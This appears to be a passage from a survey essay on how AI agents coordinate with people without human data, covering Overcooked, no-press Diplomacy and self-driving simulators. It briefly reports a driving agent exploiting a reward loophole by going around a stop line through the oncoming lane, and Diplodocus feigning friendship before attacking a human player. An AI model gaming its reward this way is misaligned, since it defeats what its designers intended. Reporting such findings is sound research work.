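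To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, scoop the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving hatch. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Both cooks act at once, and neither can walk through the other. Each of the five kitchens leaves them something different to settle:

| Kitchen | Shape | What the cooks have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room | Who gives way |
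| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms, each better placed for a different job | Who fills the pots and who serves |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop | Whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Onions and dishes in one room, pots and hatch in the other | What to pass across, and when |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a long counter | Which way to walk, and whether to pass onions over the counter |

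The direction in which the cooks move around the ring is arbitrary, but the division of labour is only partly arbitrary, because a cook standing next to the onions has a reason to fetch them.

### What a partner's mistake costs

Self-play had produced agents that could compete with human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success wouldn't carry over to cooperation, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent while a partner's mistakes hurt it.

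In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Let U(a, b) be the agent's average score when it plays strategy a and its opponent plays b. The agent can choose the strategy with the best worst case, which guarantees it an average of at least

v = max_a min_b U(a, b)

If self-play converges to an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, the agent's strategy guarantees it at least v, the value of the game. This holds against any opponent, including people whose habits the agent has never seen. In a cooperative game, self-play instead trains the agent to maximize J(a, a), the score strategy a gets with a copy of itself. A high J(a, a) does not guarantee any minimum for J(a, b), the score with a partner who plays a different strategy b.

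Carroll and colleagues illustrated the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch that would give it 3 points if the opponent played perfectly, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch that leads to 8 points if its partner makes the best move, but the partner blunders and they get 1, the lowest score in the game.

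### A crude model of people

Carroll and colleagues recorded people cooking together, kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, and split the games into two halves. They trained a clone on one half for an agent to practise with, and a human proxy on the other half for testing. Both models were crude and sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

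Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy. The agent trained with the clone did better with the proxy than the self-play agents did, even though the clone and the proxy were built from different games.

The researchers also tested a planner in two of the kitchens. At each step it computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took its own first action, observed what its partner did and planned again. With a copy of itself it outscored the self-play agents, but with the proxy its score fell sharply. This seemed to be because its plans assumed a partner as efficient as itself, and people are much slower. A planner that had the proxy's exact policy did far better, but one that used the clone as its model of the proxy often got stuck in a loop. The first planner mostly lacked information about how slowly people move, rather than a convention, and it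 had no way of learning this from what it observed.

In a study, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for first in the other two. Its advantage over the self-play agents was smaller than in simulation, probably because people, unlike the proxy, learned those agents' habits and adjusted to them. The researchers left out games in which people seemed to be obstructing the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

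The conventions showed up in how the agents played. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would walk one way, and kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the other. The clone-trained agent used both pots. When it carried onions around the ring, it tended to go whichever way the person was going.

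### Many partners instead of human ones

The clone-trained agent could have benefited from learning about people or simply from practising with a partner unlike itself. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to get the same benefit from artificial partners, with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions.
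2. Save three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the finished agent, and finished.
3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent to score well with them.

Because the partners can't change, the new agent has to adapt to them. If some walk clockwise and others anticlockwise, it must watch which way its partner goes.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with the self-play agent or with one trained on a human clone. People also preferred it to both, though only narrowly over the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person moved.

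This shows that an agent can cooperate well with people in this game without training on human data. It doesn't show that human data has little to add, because the rival's clone had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen. Human data also influenced the design of Fictitious Co-Play, because the researchers chose 32 partners after testing different numbers with a human proxy.

Most of the improvement came from practice with partners who played badly, rather than from covering more conventions. An agent trained with only the 32 finished partners, which already differed in their conventions, averaged 4.7 deliveries with the human proxy. Adding the untrained and half-trained versions raised the average to 10.6. People in the study spent much of their time standing still, which a finished self-play agent rarely does.

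### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had suggested another way to fix self-play, by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens so that it had to learn more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) did this with a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agent trained only with itself, and never in the original five kitchens.

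Jha and colleagues tested the cross-environment agent with 80 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It outscored Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens, but scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its moves. People rated the cross-environment agent as more cooperative than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think it learned a general norm of keeping out of people's way, even if that sometimes meant scoring fewer points. This norm serves a practical purpose, so an agent can discover it without knowing anyone's conventions.

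Training in varied surroundings doesn't always prevent arbitrary habits, though. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents score only if they both go to the same place, out of two options. Agents trained across many versions of this game coped with new locations but did worse with unfamiliar partners. Training with varied partners as well roughly doubled the score when both the partner and the locations were new.

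In a study where 73 people played Overcooked with AI agents, the combined method scored higher than the five other methods tested. E3T was not one of them. The agent also seemed to judge how good its partner was. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish the other one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the pot that needed one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

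Other recent work also varies the training partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that its method, which uses a range of suboptimal partners, reduced collisions in a study with 40 people. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different kinds of cook and write a program for each. Their agent fetched onions when its partner handled the dishes, and served when its partner fetched onions. In their tests with scripted partners, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored zero with its worst partner because nearly all its training partners had fetched onions themselves, so it had never learned to fetch them.

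A population built by self-play can therefore miss a division of labour that would be obvious to people. The language model filled the gap, but it relied on human data, having learned from human writing what cooks might do. One criterion for a good description was whether a real player could plausibly behave that way. Teiletche and colleagues haven't yet tested the resulting agent with people.

### Whether the old kitchens test conventions

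*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether any of these results had much to do with conventions. An agent can fail with a stranger because the two follow incompatible rules, or because the stranger has led it into a situation it never met in training. A variant of the Cat and Dog game illustrates the second problem. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can tell which she saw. No convention is needed, yet self-play agents failed with strangers because Bob had learned to read only the bulbs his training partner used.

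To see how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this sort, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten that also practised only with themselves, but started each game from a situation that had come up when members of the group played together. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: with itself | Ordinary: with strangers | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with strangers |
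|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no loss to recover. In the others, varied starts recovered much of the loss, although no agent had trained with another. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. They argue that when both cooks see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current situation, whatever happened before, so the cooks fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately.

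That conclusion is a little too strong. With varied starts, agents in Coordination Ring, the kitchen where the cooks must agree on a direction, still scored 71 points less with strangers than with themselves. The strangers were also programs rather than people. Carroll's planner could handle any situation in its two kitchens and still did badly with the human proxy, so unfamiliar situations can't be the whole explanation for failures with people. But both this experiment and the Fictitious Co-Play results suggest that incompatible conventions caused less of the trouble than they appeared to.

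### When only one cook knows the recipe

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where conventions matter more. Each cook sees only nearby squares, there are several possible recipes, and only one cook can see which soup to make. In one kitchen, that cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows the recipe to the other, much as Alice could give up some reward to remove the wall in the Cat and Dog game. Another kitchen has no button, but the cooks find out after each delivery whether the soup was right. In a third, the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from what the partner puts in the pot.

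The table gives average scores for the simpler version of each kitchen. Wrong soups lose points, so scores can be negative.

| Source of information | Self-play, with itself | Self-play, with strangers | Varied starts, with strangers | Other-play, with strangers | Fictitious Co-Play, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Result of each delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
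| Partner's ingredients | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Self-play agents invented private signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter, and unfamiliar partners misread them. Varied starting states helped most in the third kitchen, where the informed cook's ordinary work reveals the recipe, and much less where the cooks relied on a code. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the kitchen whose button works without prior agreement, but they didn't report testing it. Their Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with relatively few partners and might have done better with more.

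The old kitchens differ in what a cook can see and how much a mistake matters. In Coordination Ring, the partner's first few steps usually show which way they are going. Suppose a wrong guess wastes four steps in a 400-step game. An agent that guesses wrong half the time loses 0.5% of the game on average, so knowing in advance which way people walk helps very little. Being willing to give way helps far more, because two cooks who both refuse can stay stuck until time runs out. Two who both keep stepping aside have the telephone problem again, but it ends if one of them is a person who keeps walking.

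In the kitchen with feedback, an agent could in principle learn its partner's code in the same way, by trying an interpretation and seeing whether the soup was right. But each attempt takes a whole soup and may lose points, and none of the methods tested was good at this. In Hanabi, a misread hint can lose a card the team can't replace, so knowing the convention beforehand is much more valuable.

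## Diplomacy without messages

Players in Hanabi and Overcooked share a score, so nobody gains by misleading a partner. In the board game Diplomacy, first sold in 1959, seven players each lead a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for control of the map. They still need each other. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game is designed so that nobody can win without help. Players normally negotiate between moves, but in the version without messages, known as no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, they can communicate only through the orders they give their units.

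### What an order can tell the others

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and wins by controlling 18 centres. On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit's hold or move. Players can support any unit, including a rival's.

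All units are equally strong, so one unit can't drive out another without support. Suppose Russia has a unit in Warsaw, Germany has one next door in Silesia, and Austria has one next door in Galicia. Germany and Austria could take Warsaw together, but only if exactly one of them moves in:

| | Germany moves in | Germany supports Austria |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria moves in** | Nobody gets in | Austria takes Warsaw |
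| **Austria supports Germany** | Germany takes Warsaw | Nobody moves |

This is like the telephone problem, except that each player would rather take Warsaw themselves. The support order must also name the exact move it supports. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, point out that each way of matching orders can be a stable equilibrium, and that a player used to one way will fail to match orders with a player used to another.

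Orders can also signal intentions. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, describes an example in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When he was playing Austria, Italy entered one of his home centres early, which gunboat players often treat as an act of war. Italy then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units in holding their positions, though this served no tactical purpose. He took these orders to mean that Italy wanted to work with him.

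A newcomer could work out some of this from the rules. Fleets can't enter inland provinces such as Vienna and Budapest, so they threaten Austria less than armies do. The pointless support orders don't guarantee what Italy will do next, but Italy had little reason to give them except to seem friendly. Hanabi beginners make the same kind of inference when they assume that a hint has a purpose.

### Training without human games

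Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a single turn, so DORA had to find good ones without checking them all. Its training repeated these steps:

1. One neural network suggests sets of orders for every player. Another estimates how well each player will do from the resulting positions.
2. A search looks for an approximate equilibrium among the suggestions, in which no player could gain much by switching alone.
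3. The program changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time, and adds a changed set to the suggestions if it would do better.
4. The copies usually play the equilibrium, and both networks learn from the result.

The researchers first tested the method on a two-player version, France against Austria. This version is zero-sum, so the guarantee described for competitive self-play applies if training reaches an equilibrium. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against DORA. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices.

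An agent trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of their games, so DORA was some way from an equilibrium. But it had learned to outplay the best human players at this version of the game without training on human games.

### One stranger among six

The researchers then trained a DORA agent for the seven-player game. To test it, they put one agent in a game with six copies of another. If nobody wins outright, a player with C centres scores

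C² / (sum of every player's squared centres)

The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players would average 14.3%.

The other agents had all learned from people. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, which imitates players from 46,148 games and searches one turn ahead. SearchBot averaged 26.6% in anonymous games with people and ranked 17th of 901 players on a popular website. The last agent, labelled "human-started agent" in the table, used much the same learning method as DORA but began with networks trained on human games.

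| A and B | One A among six Bs | One B among six As |
|---|---|---|
| DORA and DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and the human-started agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA and a second DORA run | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |

If one agent were simply stronger than another, it would score above an equal share (14.3%) when playing alone against six copies of the weaker agent, and the weaker agent would score below that in the reverse test. The human-started agent and SearchBot show this pattern, and so do DORA and DipNet. But when DORA and SearchBot play each other, whichever agent is alone scores below an equal share. If DORA were just weaker, a lone SearchBot should have done well against six DORAs, but it was almost wiped out.

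The two DORA runs are even better evidence, because they used the same method with different random seeds, yet the agent from each run did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can settle into different equilibria and that outsiders do badly in each.

Where training starts affects which equilibrium an agent reaches, and further training can lead it away from the human one. The human-started agent's score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000, even though the researchers restricted its training games to orders suggested by a model of human play. A version without this restriction scored only 18.6% after 300,000 updates.

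### Staying close to human play

A later agent, Diplodocus, used human games to keep its planning close to what people do. The method comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They first trained a clone on human games. Its policy, τ, gives the probability that a person would choose each set of orders. Player i then looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

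uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score when the others play π₋ᵢ. The penalty D_KL is the average of log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over the orders a that the player might choose. It is zero if the player matches the clone exactly, and grows as the player favours orders that people rarely give. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the player only maximises its expected score, and as λ becomes very large it copies the clone, including the clone's mistakes.

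If the others' policies are fixed, the best policy for any λ above zero is

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ)

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score from orders a. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B would score 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time.

If A and B would score the same, the player chooses between them in the same proportion as people do, however small λ is. Data from human games therefore breaks the ties that planning leaves, much as the shared random formula did for other-play. Jacob and colleagues found that in Diplomacy, this kind of search predicted human moves as accurately as imitation and played much better.

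In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined this search with self-play to train Diplodocus. During a game, it models the players with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It therefore predicts somewhat human-like play from others while playing mostly for its own score. On the first turn it uses 0.01, which makes its openings more like human ones.

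### The tournament with people

The researchers tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people: two versions of Diplodocus, a new DORA, and BRBot. BRBot was trained like Diplodocus, except that it learned to maximize its score against six models that imitated human players. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
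|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranks adjust for the strength of the opposition and for the power each participant played. The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different λ values, with High staying closer to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or show a clear difference between it and BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to luck.

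Even so, DORA got close to an equal share against people without having learned anything from human games. Not knowing their customs hurt its results but did not stop it from being competitive.

Later work suggests that an agent may need fewer game records than these did. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned language model beat Cicero, Meta's agent for the version with messages, at no-press Diplomacy using 1.5% of the data Cicero required. But the 1.5% figure doesn't count what the language model had already learned from human writing.

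### Missing customs or missing skill

DORA's low score with people could have at least three causes. It may not have known their customs, it may have been a weak player overall, or it may have been weak only in positions that its copies never reached. Unfamiliar positions accounted for much of the trouble in Overcooked. The two DORA runs that did badly with each other should have been about equally skilled, so overall weakness is an unlikely explanation for that result, but unfamiliar positions could still explain it.

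There is some direct evidence that DORA played weakly in games with people. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them, and all three rated DORA poorly. One thought it made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", which ignorance of customs wouldn't explain. DORA's success in the two-player version doesn't refute this criticism, because that was a separate agent with a larger network. But the experts weren't entirely reliable judges of strength. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", although it averaged 26%.

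BRBot is the closest thing to a control. It had the same kind of network as DORA but trained in games with imitations of human players, and it scored ten points more. That training also gave it practice in positions that people reach and taught it to exploit their mistakes. Two of the three experts rated its ability to cooperate as poor, and the third thought its constant signalling often backfired. Its advantage over DORA may therefore have had little to do with conventions.

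A better control would train Diplodocus again with τ copied from a second DORA run instead of from people. This τ would still steer the agent towards sensible orders, but its conventions would not come from people. If the new agent did as well with people as the original, the benefit of τ would come mainly from general skill. If it did only as well as DORA, human data would provide something that a competent non-human model couldn't.

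That still wouldn't separate the effect of customs from the effect of unfamiliar positions. To do so, researchers could start some of DORA's training games from positions in human games, without showing it what people did next. Any improvement would come from familiarity with the positions. They could also test DORA in endgames with only two players left, where customs for choosing allies no longer matter, so mistakes would point to a lack of skill.

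### Whom the others attack

Breaking a custom in a purely cooperative game hurts an agent through the misunderstanding it causes, but in Diplomacy it may also give the other players a reason to attack. One expert noted that DORA often attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Another thought that its friendly support orders were "pretty good" but that it failed to allow for vindictiveness. When playing Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack.

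An agent that expects everyone to play for the best score will underestimate vindictiveness, which isn't a convention. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, so it had no way to learn how people respond to a grievance. Some of the knowledge it lacked was probably about people in general rather than gunboat customs.

Players who want to gang up on someone also have to agree on a target, and anyone who stands out is an obvious choice. Bakhtin and colleagues kept the players anonymous partly because people might otherwise have joined forces against the program. An agent with strange habits could become a focal point in the same way, even if its moves were sound.

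Knowing the signals isn't enough to win allies, either. The expert who found BRBot's signalling excessive pointed out that offering friendship to every player is the same as offering it to none. An agent that signals friendship well may also still attack. In Zijlstra's game, Diplodocus played Italy. Its fleets and support orders persuaded him to cooperate and leave himself slightly exposed, and it immediately launched what he called "a crippling attack".

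Breaking with custom can also help a player. According to Zijlstra, players traditionally rely on armies when playing Germany, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players didn't attack, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat. Diplodocus's tournament score therefore reflects how well it predicted people, which helped it both cooperate with them and take advantage of them.

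## Driving among other people

Drivers have less reason than Diplomacy players to deceive one another. They have different destinations and each might like to go first, but nobody gains from a crash. Physics, law and local habit all shape how they drive, and a planner can infer some of these more easily than others.

### What a newcomer could work out

Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when it switched to the right. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and more than 90% of Swedish drivers had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic because it helps the driver see past the vehicle in front. A planner who knew these facts but had never seen a Swedish road would probably have kept right in 1966 and driven into oncoming traffic. Watching a few cars go by would have corrected the mistake. Okinawa switched from right to left in 1978 to match the rest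 of Japan.

The safe distance between two cars follows from physics. If both travel at speed v and brake equally hard, but the rear car starts braking r seconds after the front one, it needs a gap of at least v × r. Suppose a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and a computer takes 0.1. At 20 metres per second, the person needs 30 metres and the computer needs 2.

Anyone can derive the formula, but the value of r depends on the driver. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that self-play cars may drive closer together than people's comfort and reaction times would allow, because each treats the others as copies of itself. If such a car pulls in 10 metres ahead of a person, the person has too little room, though a copy of the car would have enough.

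Other practices are partly constrained:

| Practice | What a planner can work out | What varies by place |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding at an unmarked junction | One driver has to wait | Which driver waits |
| Merging where a lane ends | Taking turns lets both queues move | Whether to merge early or at the last moment |
| Flashing headlights | The driver wants attention | Whether it means "go ahead" or "I'm coming through" |

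### Practising without human drivers

The largest attempt to train a driver without human examples used a simulator called Gigaflow. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) had one neural network control every moving car, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 on a map. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on eight graphics processors.

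The researchers then tested the agent, without further training, on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow agent | Best earlier result | Other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 | Followed hand-written rules |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | Followed lane centres, with speeds from a formula |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 | Followed recorded human paths, with speeds from a formula |

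All the scores are out of 100, and the researchers devised the Waymax score themselves. In Waymax, the agent was in 187 collisions across 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that it had caused and could have avoided only five of them.

These results are weaker evidence about human conventions than they seem. The Intelligent Driver Model set the other cars' speeds in nuPlan and Waymax, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the agent as driving among recorded human drivers. This formula speeds a car up towards a target speed and slows it down when it gets close to the car in front. It has no rule for who should go first at a junction.

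In another test, the agent averaged more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the test used self-play, with every car driven by a copy of the agent set to drive cautiously, so it didn't measure how safely the agent drives among people.

The researchers also measured how closely the agent's driving resembled that of recorded human drivers. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recorded drivers and 0.66 for the best of the imitation methods listed. Leaving every car parked scored 0.50. On speed alone, the agent scored 0.26 and the recorded drivers 0.56. So without human data, the agent had learned to avoid crashes much better than it had learned how fast people drive.

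### What the map and the rewards supplied

The agent never saw a human driver, but it received some human driving conventions. Its map gave the permitted direction of each lane, and it could see the angle between its car and that direction. It also knew its maximum speed, and the waypoints on its route usually followed the direction of traffic. Separate rewards encouraged it to stay centred in its lane and to drive the right way, and a penalty discouraged it from crossing a stop line at a red light.

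The reward for driving the right way was strong. In the settings for the long self-play test, a car going the wrong way at v metres per second loses about

0.025 × (1 + v) points per second

Driving the wrong way at 10 metres per second loses 0.275 points per second, so less than four seconds of it cancels the one point earned for reaching a waypoint. During training, the researchers varied the strength of this penalty from car to car, so that the agent also met a few drivers who went against the traffic.

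They also trained the agent on mirror images of their maps. Reflecting a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the agent had to get the correct side from the lane directions instead of learning a fixed habit. The nuPlan benchmark includes roads in Singapore, where people drive on the left, as well as three American cities. The agent's success there shows that it can follow either rule when the map specifies it, but not that it could infer which rule people use. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer one side, so without lane directions, two training runs might settle on opposite sides, like the swerving robots.

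The agent did learn other behaviour that nobody had specified. It took turns when lanes merged, handled crowded roundabouts and waited for gaps before turning across oncoming traffic. These habits are useful whoever else is on the road. It also learned to cope with bad drivers, because the researchers had up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see others and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason. Like practice with incompetent partners in Overcooked, this can reduce the need for a convention, because a cautious driver can survive a misunderstanding.

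### Stop lines in Tartu

Self-play has also produced driving that conflicts with the rules of a particular city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents in a similar way on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the agents on real roads. The map marks the stop lines where cars on side roads must give way, but the researchers did not reward the agents for obeying them.

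The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the cars would crash if neither slowed down. No cars crashed, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. The researchers then hid the stop lines and reran the encounters, and only one outcome changed.

This is a failure of convention in the strict sense. The agents had found a reliable way to decide who went first, perhaps from small differences in speed and position, but people in Tartu use a different one. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and more often than not it would pull out.

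More training might not fix this, because nothing in the rewards favours the local rule over the agents' own. The Gigaflow agent almost never broke the stop-sign rules in CARLA, but its success is hard to interpret because the paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, while the appendix lists one only for red lights. Sisask and colleagues noticed this conflict and weren't sure how stop lines had been treated.

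Several of the Tartu agents' other failures had different causes:

- **Red lights:** The researchers reviewed 110 violations in CARLA. They estimated that 84% happened because CARLA and their own simulator disagreed about when a car has entered a junction. In the rest, the agent avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the stop line in the oncoming lane. It had found a loophole in the reward, which penalised crossing a line rather than entering the junction.
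- **Crossings:** When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the agent stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking, it gave way in 85%, usually by passing behind them. The agent had learned not to hit people, which a collision penalty can teach, but not that someone waiting at a crossing expects it to stop.
- **Standoffs:** Sometimes the agent pulled out to pass a car and met another coming towards it. Both braked, and then neither moved. CARLA's programmed driver was partly to blame, because it did nothing to resolve the standoff either.

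The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one in these tests had trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's, so a larger version might well handle crossings better. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding rewards for some of the missing rules, but they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line, so they suggest learning such rules from human driving.

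### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already tried this with 30 minutes of recorded driving. Like the Hanabi proxies, their agent trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate the recorded drivers.

The test used 10,000 scenes unfamiliar to the agents. In each, the agent drove one car while the other cars repeated what their human drivers had done when the scene was recorded.

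| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty nearly halved the collisions. In the 200 training scenes, where the agents controlled every car, it also reduced the average distance from the human driver's recorded position from 1.32 to 0.54. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and attributed the safer driving to two changes: the agent drove more like the human drivers, which made their actions easier to anticipate, and it kept further away from other cars. Keeping further away would help with almost any partner.

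Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving this method needs. They gave their agents far more practice, about 63 years of it, and a very simple reward: one point for reaching the destination and minus one for crashing or leaving the road. These are the results with replayed human drivers:

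| Human driving used | Collisions the agent caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data reduced the agent's at-fault collisions by two-thirds and made them less severe. About 23% of collisions caused by the pure self-play agent involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for an agent trained with human data. The score for resemblance to human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and didn't improve with more. An agent trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving scored higher, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

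The agent trained with 30 minutes of data collided less often than the pure self-play agent but left the road more often. As a result, it completed 96.8% of scenes without a collision or departure from the road, almost the same as the 96.7% for pure self-play.

Practice also accounted for more of the progress than human data did. Agents trained purely by self-play collided with replayed drivers in 27.3% of scenes in the 2024 study and 2.7% in the 2026 study, where they had about 140 times as much practice. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different simulators and chose which car to control differently. As in Overcooked, a lack of skill apparently explained much of what had looked like a clash of conventions.

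But practice alone may not be enough. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested agents during training runs of up to 100 billion steps and found that more self-play didn't close the gap between how well they drove among copies of themselves and how well they drove among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. It recommends varying the rewards so that the copies behave differently, as Gigaflow did.

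### What the human data taught

Much of the improvement in the 2026 study seems to have come from agents driving more slowly. Pure self-play agents finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while those trained with human data took 6.4. The self-play agents' positions differed from the human drivers' by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres to the side, so they mostly took the routes people took, but too fast. Human data reduced these differences to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

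Cornelisse and colleagues explain that the agent rushes because its training method gives more weight to early rewards than to late ones, whereas people are content to arrive on time. Knowing this about people is useful, but it isn't knowledge of a convention. Limiting the agent's speed without showing it any human driving would help separate the effect of rushing from the effect of not knowing human conventions.

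The experiment also couldn't test the most arbitrary rule, which side of the road to drive on. Each scene lasted nine seconds, and even the agents trained without human demonstrations took their starting positions and destinations from the recordings. A car that starts in the correct lane and has to reach a point further along it has little opportunity to choose the wrong side.

Replayed drivers are also a poor test of conventions that depend on what each driver expects of the other. They never wait for the agent or hesitate when it does something strange, and they may drive into it from behind. An agent can learn to avoid them, but the replay can't show whether people would understand its behavior. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't know how well their results would carry over to real roads.

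Other researchers disagree about how much human data to use. *SPACeR* (2025) guides self-play with a much larger model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) uses no demonstrations and argues that a penalty like Cornelisse and Vinitsky's ties the agent to recorded behaviour and limits what it can discover. *SHRED* (2026) also uses no recorded journeys, but gives drivers, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards and ways of moving.

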